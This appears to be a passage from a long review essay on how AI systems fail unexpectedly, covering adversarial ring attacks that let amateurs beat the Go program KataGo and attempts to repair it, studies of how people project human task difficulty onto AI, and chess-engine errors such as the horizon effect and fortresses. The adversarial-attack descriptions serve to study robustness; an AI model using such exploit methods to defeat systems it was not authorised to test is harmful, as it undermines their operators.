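For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could cope with the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it could beat KataGo again. KataGo learned each defence quickly, soon winning more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. It used another ring, with a smaller group inside. Human players find the ninth attack about as easy to stop as the earlier ones, so KataGo must have learned much narrower defences than a person would.

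The repeated training made attacks harder at high levels of search. A fresh attacker with no exposure to the intermediate rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair also seems to have weakened ordinary play, since the unrepaired June 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against the repaired version. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so the procedure was limited mainly by how quickly it could produce attacks to learn from.

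The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, in which a layer can combine information from points anywhere on the board. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best human players. It lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played it, and 78% to a retrained one, even at 65,536 visits. The amount of computing used to train the attacker looks very large in the table because the transformer had little training, but the additional training for this attack took less computing than training the transformer did.

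### KataGo in 2026

The win rates that Tseng and colleagues reported may no longer hold, because the newest network they tested dates from May 2024 and volunteers are still training KataGo. Strong new networks appeared on KataGo's website in March and April 2026. The site's ratings don't show whether these networks can still be exploited, because they come from games between KataGo networks that weren't trained to exploit each other's weaknesses. A weakness they all share would hardly affect the ratings. Replaying the old attacks wouldn't help much either, since KataGo may simply have learned to handle those particular attacks. The best test would be to train a new attacker against a 2026 network.

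A three-game match in July 2026 provides more recent evidence of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But he started every game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* does not mention the handicap in its headline, which makes KataGo sound much weaker than the match showed it to be.

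Shin seems to have won by good play rather than with an exploit. In the second game, he chose a long opening sequence known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which earlier Go programs used to misplay. Developers had long since taken countermeasures, and according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose the sequence because it settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. The deciding game was mostly a quiet contest for territory, according to 信報財經新聞, and Shin won it by 11.5 points. The world's best player needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo by good play, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier KataGo bot while giving it nine stones.

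### What goes wrong inside the network

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu describes editing positions that KataGo misjudges. If the edit cuts the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement goes away. KataGo also handles many other problems in which a group has inner liberties, so those liberties alone can't explain the error.

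Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels, which are separate streams of information within a layer, differed sharply. Training on attack positions changed the activity of the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where the network's treatment of rings goes wrong, but not what those channels calculate.

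Wu conjectures that a convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties to the number it receives. In a chain with two ends, the counting stops at the ends and the total is right, but in a ring it can go round again. Suppose a ring of 12 stones has 5 liberties and the totals travel clockwise by one stone per step. The count at each stone is correctly 5 after 12 steps, but it rises to 10 after 24 steps and 15 after 36. A program that counts 15 liberties would rate the ring as safe and leave it undefended.

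A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, and that is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary games, so the network gains almost nothing by learning such a method. Small rings, such as those around a single eye, are common and easy to process at once, and they cause no trouble. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that large rings are both awkward for convolutional networks and too rare in training.

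Results from a vision transformer later undermined the first half of this account. A transformer doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, yet this one was vulnerable to the same trap, even on small boards of 11 by 11. Convolution therefore can't be necessary for the weakness, although it may still explain the form the error takes in KataGo. The second half has held up better. Wu reports that KataGo's judgement of many ring positions improved dramatically within two months of adding a few tenths of a percent of such games to its training.

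Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side is likely to attack a ring, and the program doesn't learn to defend one. This is also a conjecture, but it fits well with Wu's point about rarity and explains why programs built by different teams share the weakness, since nearly all of them learned in the same way. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying training against a varied population of opponents, which might avoid the problem.

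The gift attack may have a different cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the repairs, had blamed convolutions but withdrew that explanation after the transformer result. The commenter suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the collapse so long that the network doesn't detect it in advance. That would explain why more search defeats the gift attack much more reliably than the original ring attack. Nobody has tested the idea directly.

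### Average strength, worst-case strength and the word "superhuman"

If amateurs can beat KataGo in this way, is it superhuman? The answer depends partly on which opponents count. Let w(π, σ) be the probability that program π beats opponent σ, and let p(σ) be how often π meets that opponent. Average-case strength is

Σ p(σ) · w(π, σ)

and worst-case strength is the smallest value of w(π, σ) over all possible opponents. Against professionals who play normally, KataGo's average is close to 100%. Its worst case, for the network of June 2022 with 4,096 visits, is below 3%. The rules Wang and colleagues used make draws impossible, so a perfect player who took each colour half the time would win at least half its games against anyone. KataGo was therefore very far from perfect play, even though it was much better than any human on average.

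Normal games were unlikely to reveal this weakness. If a dangerous ring appears in 1 game in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An evaluator who watched KataGo beat professionals in a hundred games would probably never see the weakness, but the adversary creates such a ring in almost every game.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard than average strength, which they call human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who gets no hindsight. The program is human-robust if that person could never consistently and deliberately do much better. KataGo fails easily, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could capture the small group inside the ring and save the game. The repaired programs all fail too.

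*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally made the stronger claim that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is technically "solved" only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full board. The author changed the title but kept the claim that the programs were probably not superhuman, since strong human players could beat them.

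The most serious objection was that a computer had discovered the strategy, using a substantial fraction of KataGo's own training budget, which raised the question of whether Pelrine or the adversary had beaten KataGo. The author answered with a comparison to chess. A player who beats Magnus Carlsen using a computer's refutation of one of his favourite openings has still won the game. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score is the same whether that knowledge came from a computer, a friend or a book.

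The critic replied that it would be different if someone had unlimited access to a simulation of Carlsen and consulted it millions of times. That is closer to what the adversary did with KataGo. But nobody can memorise millions of simulated games, so a human attacker has to learn a short, general method that works in many positions. Pelrine did that and still had to apply it at the board, so I would credit him with the wins.

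 The discovery itself belongs to the adversary and the people who trained it.

Another commenter thought the weakness was specific to one program. In reply, a member of the team pointed to the wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo and to evidence that FineArt and Golaxy misjudge the same positions. The critic who had raised a similar doubt about other programs withdrew it.

The comparison with a human champion is still unfair to KataGo in one respect. The copy under attack could not learn between games, while its opponent could study it for as long as necessary. A champion who lost a ring of stones this way would work out what had happened and avoid it in the next game. But for someone playing a fixed copy of KataGo, that inability to learn limits how strong the program is, and it is why Pelrine could use the same trick in 15 games in a row.

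## Whether human difficulty is a guide to machine ability

KataGo's defeats by amateurs look absurd because they would be so surprising in a human champion. When a person fails at something easy, we can infer a lot about what else they can't do. This is partly because abilities go together, so someone who is good at algebra is usually good at fractions too. It is also because tasks have much the same order of difficulty for everyone, in part because people build on easy tasks to learn hard ones. If a job applicant can't work out 52 − 17, an employer can safely assume that they can't solve quadratic equations either.

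Human projection is the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, split the reasoning behind it into two parts. The first is an ability model, which they take from the theory of school testing. Each solver has a single level of ability θ, each task has a single level of difficulty δ, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A standard formula of this kind is

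p(θ, δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

which gives a chance of one half when ability equals difficulty. On very hard tasks, strong and weak solvers both fail nearly every time, so a failure hardly distinguishes them. On very easy tasks both seldom fail, but the weak solver fails many times as often. The model therefore predicts that failures on easy tasks are the most telling, as are successes on hard ones.

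The second part is the projection itself. People rarely know how hard a task is for a machine, so they mix in its difficulty for people:

perceived difficulty = λ · δ(human) + (1 − λ) · δ(machine)

Someone with λ = 0 does not project at all, and someone with λ = 1 applies the human order to the machine unchanged.

Suppose an employer is 90% sure that a solver is strong (θ = 4) rather than weak (θ = 1). For people, half of the problems are easy (δ = −1) and half are hard (δ = 5). A machine has the same two possible ability levels, and half of the problems are hard for it too, but which half is unrelated to what people find hard. Whichever problem the machine fails, the employer can only use the average of the failure rates for easy and hard problems.

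| Who fails, and at what | Failure rate if strong | Failure rate if weak | Chance that the solver is strong, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at an easy problem | 0.7% | 12% | 34% |
| A person, at a hard problem | 73% | 98% | 87% |
| The machine, at either | 37% | 55% | 86% |

A wrong answer to the same easy problem lowers the employer's confidence from 90% to 34% if a person gave it, but only to 86% if the machine did. An employer who projects would use the first row for the machine too, and would probably reject a strong system. The idea of a single level of ability can also fail, as it did for KataGo, its attacker and the novice.

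### What people infer when a machine fails

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to AI performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about one problem in five, whether people found the problem easy or hard. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.1 percentage points for each one-point increase in difficulty, with a standard error of 0.1 points. Its accuracy may therefore decline modestly as difficulty rises, but far less than human accuracy, which by definition falls one point for each point of difficulty.

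Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. The 911 people who predicted its results put its chances at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. A separate group of 222 predicted a decline from 85% to 30% for a randomly chosen person. The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto machines, or just that they think machines are good at mathematics. The second explanation has some support, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people predicted almost as gentle a decline for them. It also fits a trivia experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). Participants who got no feedback expected an AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less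 from topic to topic.

Dreyfuss and Raux then revealed how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked participants to reconsider its chances on another, which was always hard. Confidence fell further after an easy failure than after a hard one, and rose further after a hard success than after an easy one, as the ability model predicts. The effect was modest for easy failures and larger for hard successes. The easy problems had an average difficulty of 9 and the hard ones 77, and over that range the regression implies that failing an easy problem rather than a hard one lowers confidence by about 5 more percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. Easy failures may have had less effect because people also generalise directly between similar problems, and an easy problem that ChatGPT failed doesn't look much like the hard one they had to make a prediction about.

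A follow-up tested how projection affects decisions. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Someone who projects fully will never settle on that policy, because they will take the AI's advantage on hard problems as a sign of higher overall ability and expect it to be better on easy problems too.

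When the AI had a name and a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When it was a nameless "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people were also less likely to use the black box for everything, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, and in the second sample the researchers labelled the two sets of problems as grade-school and high-school.

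### Reasonable and unreasonable errors

Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, responds to a parent's question by picking from a store of answers that people have checked, so a typical failure is good advice that answers a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake. An answer about the best brand of baby food is a much stranger one, though both are equally useless to the parent.

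Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this. Parents rated both answers in a pair as equally useless, but a reasonable person was much more likely to have misunderstood the question in one way than in the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Half of the parents saw the reasonable errors and half saw the unreasonable ones.

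The unreasonable errors lowered the parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more. At the end, parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. The difference is statistically significant, but it is between about 6 people and 15.

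Both groups of parents were judging the same system, which gives mostly very useful answers, and its strange errors came from the same matching procedure as its understandable ones. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be confused or not listening, and either would be a reason to expect more bad answers. But Dewey only measures how similar two pieces of text are, and its measure differs slightly from what people mean by similar. Still, Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Someone who knows almost nothing about how a system works needs some basis for a first guess, and learning its strengths one task at a time would take much longer.

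### An experiment that found no clear effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or a similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex.

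Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The software drew a random price, and a participant who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is what using the tool is worth to the participant, so someone who gives it a 50% chance of success and doesn't mind risk should bid 25 cents.

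More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams made no significant difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, with an estimated difference of about 1 cent after rounding (p = 0.161).

This conflicts with the results of Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems to. The estimated difference and its standard error were both about 1 cent, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 1 cent in the opposite direction to 3 cents in the expected one. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered confidence in ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one did. With a reward of 50 cents, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents, which is within that range. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents, so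 they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the mathematics experiment. Their data are also compatible with no effect.

The designs differ in other ways that could matter:

- Participants in the mathematics experiment saw one result, while those in the diagram experiment saw ten and then a summary of the error rate. Someone who has just read that the tool fails 30% of the time has less need to infer its ability from the kind of task it failed.
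- The mathematics problems ranged from ones that almost everybody solves to ones that most people fail. A diagram with seven boxes is more work than one with three, but it isn't beyond most adults.
- The new diagrams were a mixture of easy, middling and hard. A participant who had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving the average bid unchanged.
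- A wrong diagram is an ordinary failure, whereas advice on baby food in reply to a question about car seats is bizarre. The parenting study varied how strange the error was and not how easy the task was.

Anthis and colleagues offer an explanation close to the third of these. They distinguish between how well a tool's pattern of errors matches users' expectations and how easily users can see that pattern. In their experiment, the tool failed either only on simple diagrams or only on complex ones. Users could easily notice either pattern, so even the surprising one may have done little harm. They propose testing this with errors that follow a less noticeable pattern.

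There were also some signs of the expected effect. Easy errors lowered participants' general opinion of AI's usefulness more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones, although Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis. If this result holds up, projection may weaken as people get used to machines that fail at simple things. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their mathematics experiment in December 2023, when most people had much less experience of such machines.

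### From one answer to another subject

In both experiments, participants predicted performance on more tasks of the same kind. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise across 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to moral philosophy. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it, because people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from, for example, its correct answer about a television sitcom. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 judgements.

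BERT, a small language model trained to predict when people would revise their view of an AI system's ability, gave an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Its predictions also showed the same asymmetry as the ability model. If an AI system correctly answers a basic question about colour, people probably won't change their view of its ability in chemistry, but if it answers wrongly, they may well.

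Such inferences can lead users to get worse results from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will trust it with single-variable problems, and will get more wrong answers than a user of the first model, who never tries it on calculus.

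To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them by how well BERT's simulated human expectations matched their actual answers. For each question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the expected chance of a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user who relies on a model only when at least 50% confident corresponds to α = 1, and one who requires 99% corresponds to α = 99. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 was the best of the eight for the first user, with 0.569. For the second it was the worst, with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had 0.392. The reversal is interesting, but a gap of 0.013 estimated from 500 pairs of questions is thin evidence that stronger models are worse for cautious users, and no actual user took part in this step.

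### Whether models master the easy tasks first

So far, the case against projection depends mostly on one set of school problems and one chatbot. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing short texts. They rated each item by the percentage of people they expected to fail it, and posed it in 15 different wordings.

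Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, with a high correlation on nearly every combination of task and model family. This is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that ChatGPT's accuracy stayed flat as difficulty rose. The additions had up to 100 digits, and longer sums give both people and models more chances to make mistakes. On multiple-choice school problems, ChatGPT may have been good enough that difficulty no longer mattered much and its remaining errors had other causes.

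But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a model will be reliable on easy items. A model that gets 95% of easy sums and 40% of hard ones right follows the human order closely, but still makes about ten mistakes in 200 easy sums. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which models stopped making mistakes, and found one only for GPT-4 on the easier science questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level. Larger models also didn't become reliable on easy items before improving on harder ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

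Some of the "easy" items were only relatively easy. Zhou and colleagues print three geography questions as examples. The easiest asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, and they expect 92% of people to fail it, so a wrong answer is not a conspicuous blunder. The anagrams are more convincing because the shortest have only three letters.

The newer models also gave more wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question, which makes blunders harder to anticipate. Nobody used the early models as calculators, because they failed at almost every sum. Once a model adds 50-digit numbers correctly, people reasonably trust it with 3913 + 92, so a wrong answer does damage.

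In an addendum on models released too late for the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They give similar pairs for o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. These hand-picked cases from 2024 prove that such reversals happened, but not how often. Two years later, *Humanity's First Exam* found that the order of difficulty for models was the reverse of the human one, but its questions were chosen because some model had already failed them. That selection makes a reversal much more likely, so the result can't be used to judge how well human difficulty predicts current models' errors on ordinary tasks. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' tests on 2026 models would measure that.

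### Lay people and professional evaluators

The participants in most of these experiments were members of the public who worked for a few dollars and saw only a few outcomes. A professional evaluator usually has thousands of graded answers, and so doesn't have to assume that the questions people find harder are also harder for the AI system. If the evaluator also knows how many people fail each question, checking whether the two orders of difficulty match takes an afternoon. The experiments therefore don't show that professional evaluators make the same mistakes.

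Conspicuous blunders do give some reason to test simple tasks. Evaluators have to decide what to test before they have any results, and a team that skips simple tasks because the model has passed difficult ones is assuming that what is easy for people is also easy for the model. Professional experience in a field doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI that works in it. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which good AI predictions failed to make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight.

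*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on auditing. Participants watched short image sequences of people near railway tracks and rated an AI's detection of them from 0 to 100. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people the AI had supposedly detected. Perfect detection earned an average rating of 95. The average was 29 points lower, at 66, when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, and only another 12 points lower, at 54, when it missed someone in plain sight.

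Even those 12 points may not be due to projection. People who are hard to see are often far away, so the train might still have time to brake. They also tend to appear early in a sequence, so the AI was only slow to find them. In the other sequences, it often lost someone it had already detected.

Danger affected the ratings much more than visibility did. When the AI missed a person who was hard to see, ratings averaged 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 if the person was far away and off the tracks. An instruction video had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge risk. They instead rated how well the system would prevent a collision, which is a sensible concern but not what Müller had asked about. An auditor who did the same could fail a good detector because its few misses involved people in danger, or pass a poor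 one because its misses all involved people at a safe distance.

Each of Müller's three experiments had only 33 participants, none of them chosen for expertise. Müller expects that AI specialists would pay more attention to what the system can do, that railway specialists might care even more about danger, and that training would not necessarily remove either tendency. Nobody has run the experiments with either group.

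Professionals may also fail to notice errors. Zhou and colleagues had people check the models' answers and found no level of difficulty at which the checkers reliably caught the mistakes. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on the models too much. A specialist would do better on questions in their own field, but general-purpose models answer questions in every field, and no grader can specialize in all of them.

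## Whether more computation removes the error: evidence from chess engines

An evaluator can investigate an error by a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves) without an expert to grade it, by giving the same engine the same position and letting it search longer. Only the amount of search changes, so if the error disappears, the engine already had the means to avoid it. If the error persists, the fault probably lies in how the engine guides its search, either in how it evaluates positions or in how it estimates which moves are worth searching.

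Saying that an error "persists" always means that it persists up to some amount of search. Chess is finite, so a program with unlimited time could work out every game to the end and never make a mistake, however poor its judgement. No real program comes close to this, so the important question is how quickly errors disappear as search grows.

### The horizon effect

The best-known error of this kind is the horizon effect, named by Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). An engine that looks a fixed number of moves ahead has no information about what comes later, so it may give up material just to push an unavoidable loss past that limit.

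Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), illustrates it with a program that looks three half-moves ahead, a half-move being one move by one player. The program then plays out any captures, so that it doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange, and counts the pieces. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but a second pawn will then trap it, so it is lost whatever White does. The program compares two plans:

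1. White retreats the bishop, Black advances the second pawn, and White makes some other move. The program plays out the captures and finds that the pawn takes the bishop. White loses about 3 points.
2. White first pushes a pawn to attack a knight. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop. No capture now wins the bishop, and the program ignores the pawn advance that would trap it, because that isn't a capture. White seems to lose only 1 point.

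The program chooses the second plan. On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, so it looks for another delay. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), an updated magazine article from 1983, describes the next step, in which White trades a rook for a bishop and loses 2 points. When White finally loses its own bishop, it has lost 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

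Each delay takes two half-moves, so a program has to look 2k half-moves further to see through k delays. Berliner therefore thought that searching slightly deeper would not cure the problem. Richard Greenblatt's early remedy was to follow the program's preferred line for two more half-moves, which exposed immediate threats but not slower ones. According to Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (2020), some programmers in the 1980s extended any line that looked suspicious.

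People could also trigger the error on purpose. Friedel played White against a popular 1983 chess computer set to one of its lower levels, from a position where White was losing but could capture a trapped knight. If White took the knight, the computer would win easily. Friedel instead moved the king away, and the computer gave up two pawns to "save" the knight, which let White draw.

Better search has mostly removed these errors. In another of Friedel's positions, Black wins by letting a doomed rook go, but many programs of 1983 would give up four pawns to keep it and only draw. By 2020, engines found a forced mate in a second or two, and one running in a web page won even with a millisecond per move. Modern engines also evaluate positions better, so speed explains only part of the improvement. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* still includes an example of the horizon effect,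 in which the critical moment comes later than the engine can calculate.

### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A fortress is a position where the side with less material can permanently stop the other side from breaking through, so the game is a draw. People can often recognise one from the arrangement of the pawns, without calculating.

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a famous example in 2017, hoping to learn what is special about the human brain. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. But the pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White's king can stay on the light squares forever.

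Looking further ahead doesn't help much here. Black can't make progress, but the game is drawn only when the same position occurs three times or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Until then Black still has all the extra pieces, so an evaluation that relies on material keeps scoring the position as a win. Fifty moves each is 100 half-moves, and even two options at every turn would give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, continuations. Many of them lead to the same positions, which saves some work, but the search still has to go very deep before the score changes.

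*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of black bishops in a locked, drawn position. A web version of Stockfish recognised the draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. An engine that understood why the position is locked would recognise the draw in both cases.

A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong move. A 2017 chess column in Business Standard reports that engines scored Penrose's position as lost for White but found the right moves when they had to defend it. If an engine underrates all the drawing moves equally, it can still rank them above the losing ones. But the score is still badly wrong for someone who only wants to know who is winning.

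Engines still make this mistake. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as almost certainly winning. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, then gave up its queen for a pawn and set up a fortress that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter. Leela had foreseen this and Stockfish had not. Stockfish still went on to win the match.

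Engines can also be right about a fortress for the wrong reason. ChessBase's *Computer Challenge 01* presents a fortress that White can break with a very long plan. Nearly all engines give White a winning score, which the article calls deceptive. If an engine gives a winning score whether or not a fortress can hold, we can't use that score to tell whether this one can.

### A hundred times the search

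Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero and other engines on several sets of difficult positions. The Lichess and Hard Talkchess sets contain puzzles that are hard for engines, and the Challenge set has 15 puzzles with several steps. The Penrose set has 53 positions, mostly fortresses and variations on Penrose's idea, which the engine only has to judge as won, drawn or lost. AlphaZero searched with 1 million visits and then 100 million, and Stockfish 15 had 2 minutes per move and then 20. The columns headed "failures removed" show the net share of failures that disappeared with the longer search, calculated from the published scores.

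| Set | AlphaZero, 1 million visits | AlphaZero, 100 million | Failures removed | Stockfish, 2 minutes | Stockfish, 20 minutes | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 86% | 94% | 56% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 91% |
| Hard Talkchess | 32% | 66% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 39% |
| Penrose | 41% | 45% | 7% | 42% | 57% | 25% |
| Challenge | 29% | 30% | 2% | 47% | 51% | 9% |

For AlphaZero, a hundredfold increase in search removed half of the failures on Hard Talkchess but hardly any on the Penrose set. The difference between the two sets was smaller for Stockfish, so more search can help with fortresses. Scoring may also explain some of the difference, because the Penrose set requires a correct evaluation, while the other sets require correct moves.

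Adding code to detect fortresses raised the score almost as much as extra time did. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with such code, got 54% of the Penrose set right in 2 minutes, close to Stockfish's score in 20 minutes.

The best evidence about the source of the error comes from a training experiment. Zahavy and colleagues used a weaker AlphaZero, trained on a smaller budget, which solved only 4% of the Penrose set with 1 million visits. They then trained it again, starting half of its practice games from the puzzle positions. It solved 96% after this training, although they never gave it the solutions. The network could therefore represent the knowledge it needed but had not learned it from ordinary games.

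The program learned only a narrow skill. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on the other positions and tested it on the 17 versions of Penrose's original, it got only 12% right. Fifteen of those 17 are draws, so a program that simply called every blocked position a draw would have scored 88%. KataGo's defences against ring attacks were similarly narrow.

### A team of different players

To get a variety of players, Zahavy and colleagues then trained one network to play as ten, with an added input specifying which one. Besides the usual reward for winning, nine of the players got a small reward for placing their pieces differently from the others. On each puzzle, all ten search separately, and a rule picks one answer from their search results, roughly the one with the best estimated outcome.

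With 100 million visits per player, the team solved 78% of Hard Talkchess, compared with 66% for ordinary AlphaZero. On the Penrose set, the team solved 50% and AlphaZero 45%, but the team's first player also solved 50% alone. At least one of the ten players solved 84% of Hard Talkchess and 55% of the Penrose set, so the team sometimes failed to choose a correct answer that one of its players had found. In ordinary games, choosing the best player for each opening made the team about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero.

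Ten players also use ten times as much search. To check whether this explained the gain, Zahavy and colleagues gave the first player several attempts with different random choices and compared the results with single attempts by different players. On the Lichess puzzles, the different players solved more at every search budget. One player tends to repeat its misjudgements across attempts, while another player may not share them.

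### Contradictions in an engine's scores

In the examples so far, we knew the right answers because people could prove them or stronger analysis had found them. In most positions, nobody can check a strong engine's score, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change the game.

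Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If two equivalent positions get scores a and b and their true value is v, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|

so at least one of the scores is wrong by half the difference or more. The table shows how often Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount with 400 visits, enough for it to play better than any human.

| Positions compared | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
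|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Before and after swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they do occur. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the engine gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

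More search reduced the contradictions steadily. For recommended moves, differences above 0.1 fell from 33% of positions with a single visit to 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues found that the failure rate f roughly follows a power law in the number of visits N:

f ∝ N^(−b)

The last two figures give b = ln(2.6 / 0.5) / ln 8, or about 0.8. If the trend continued, reducing these contradictions to 1 position in 100,000 would take around 8 million visits. Search has a particular advantage on this check, because scoring the position after the recommended move means looking one half-move further ahead.

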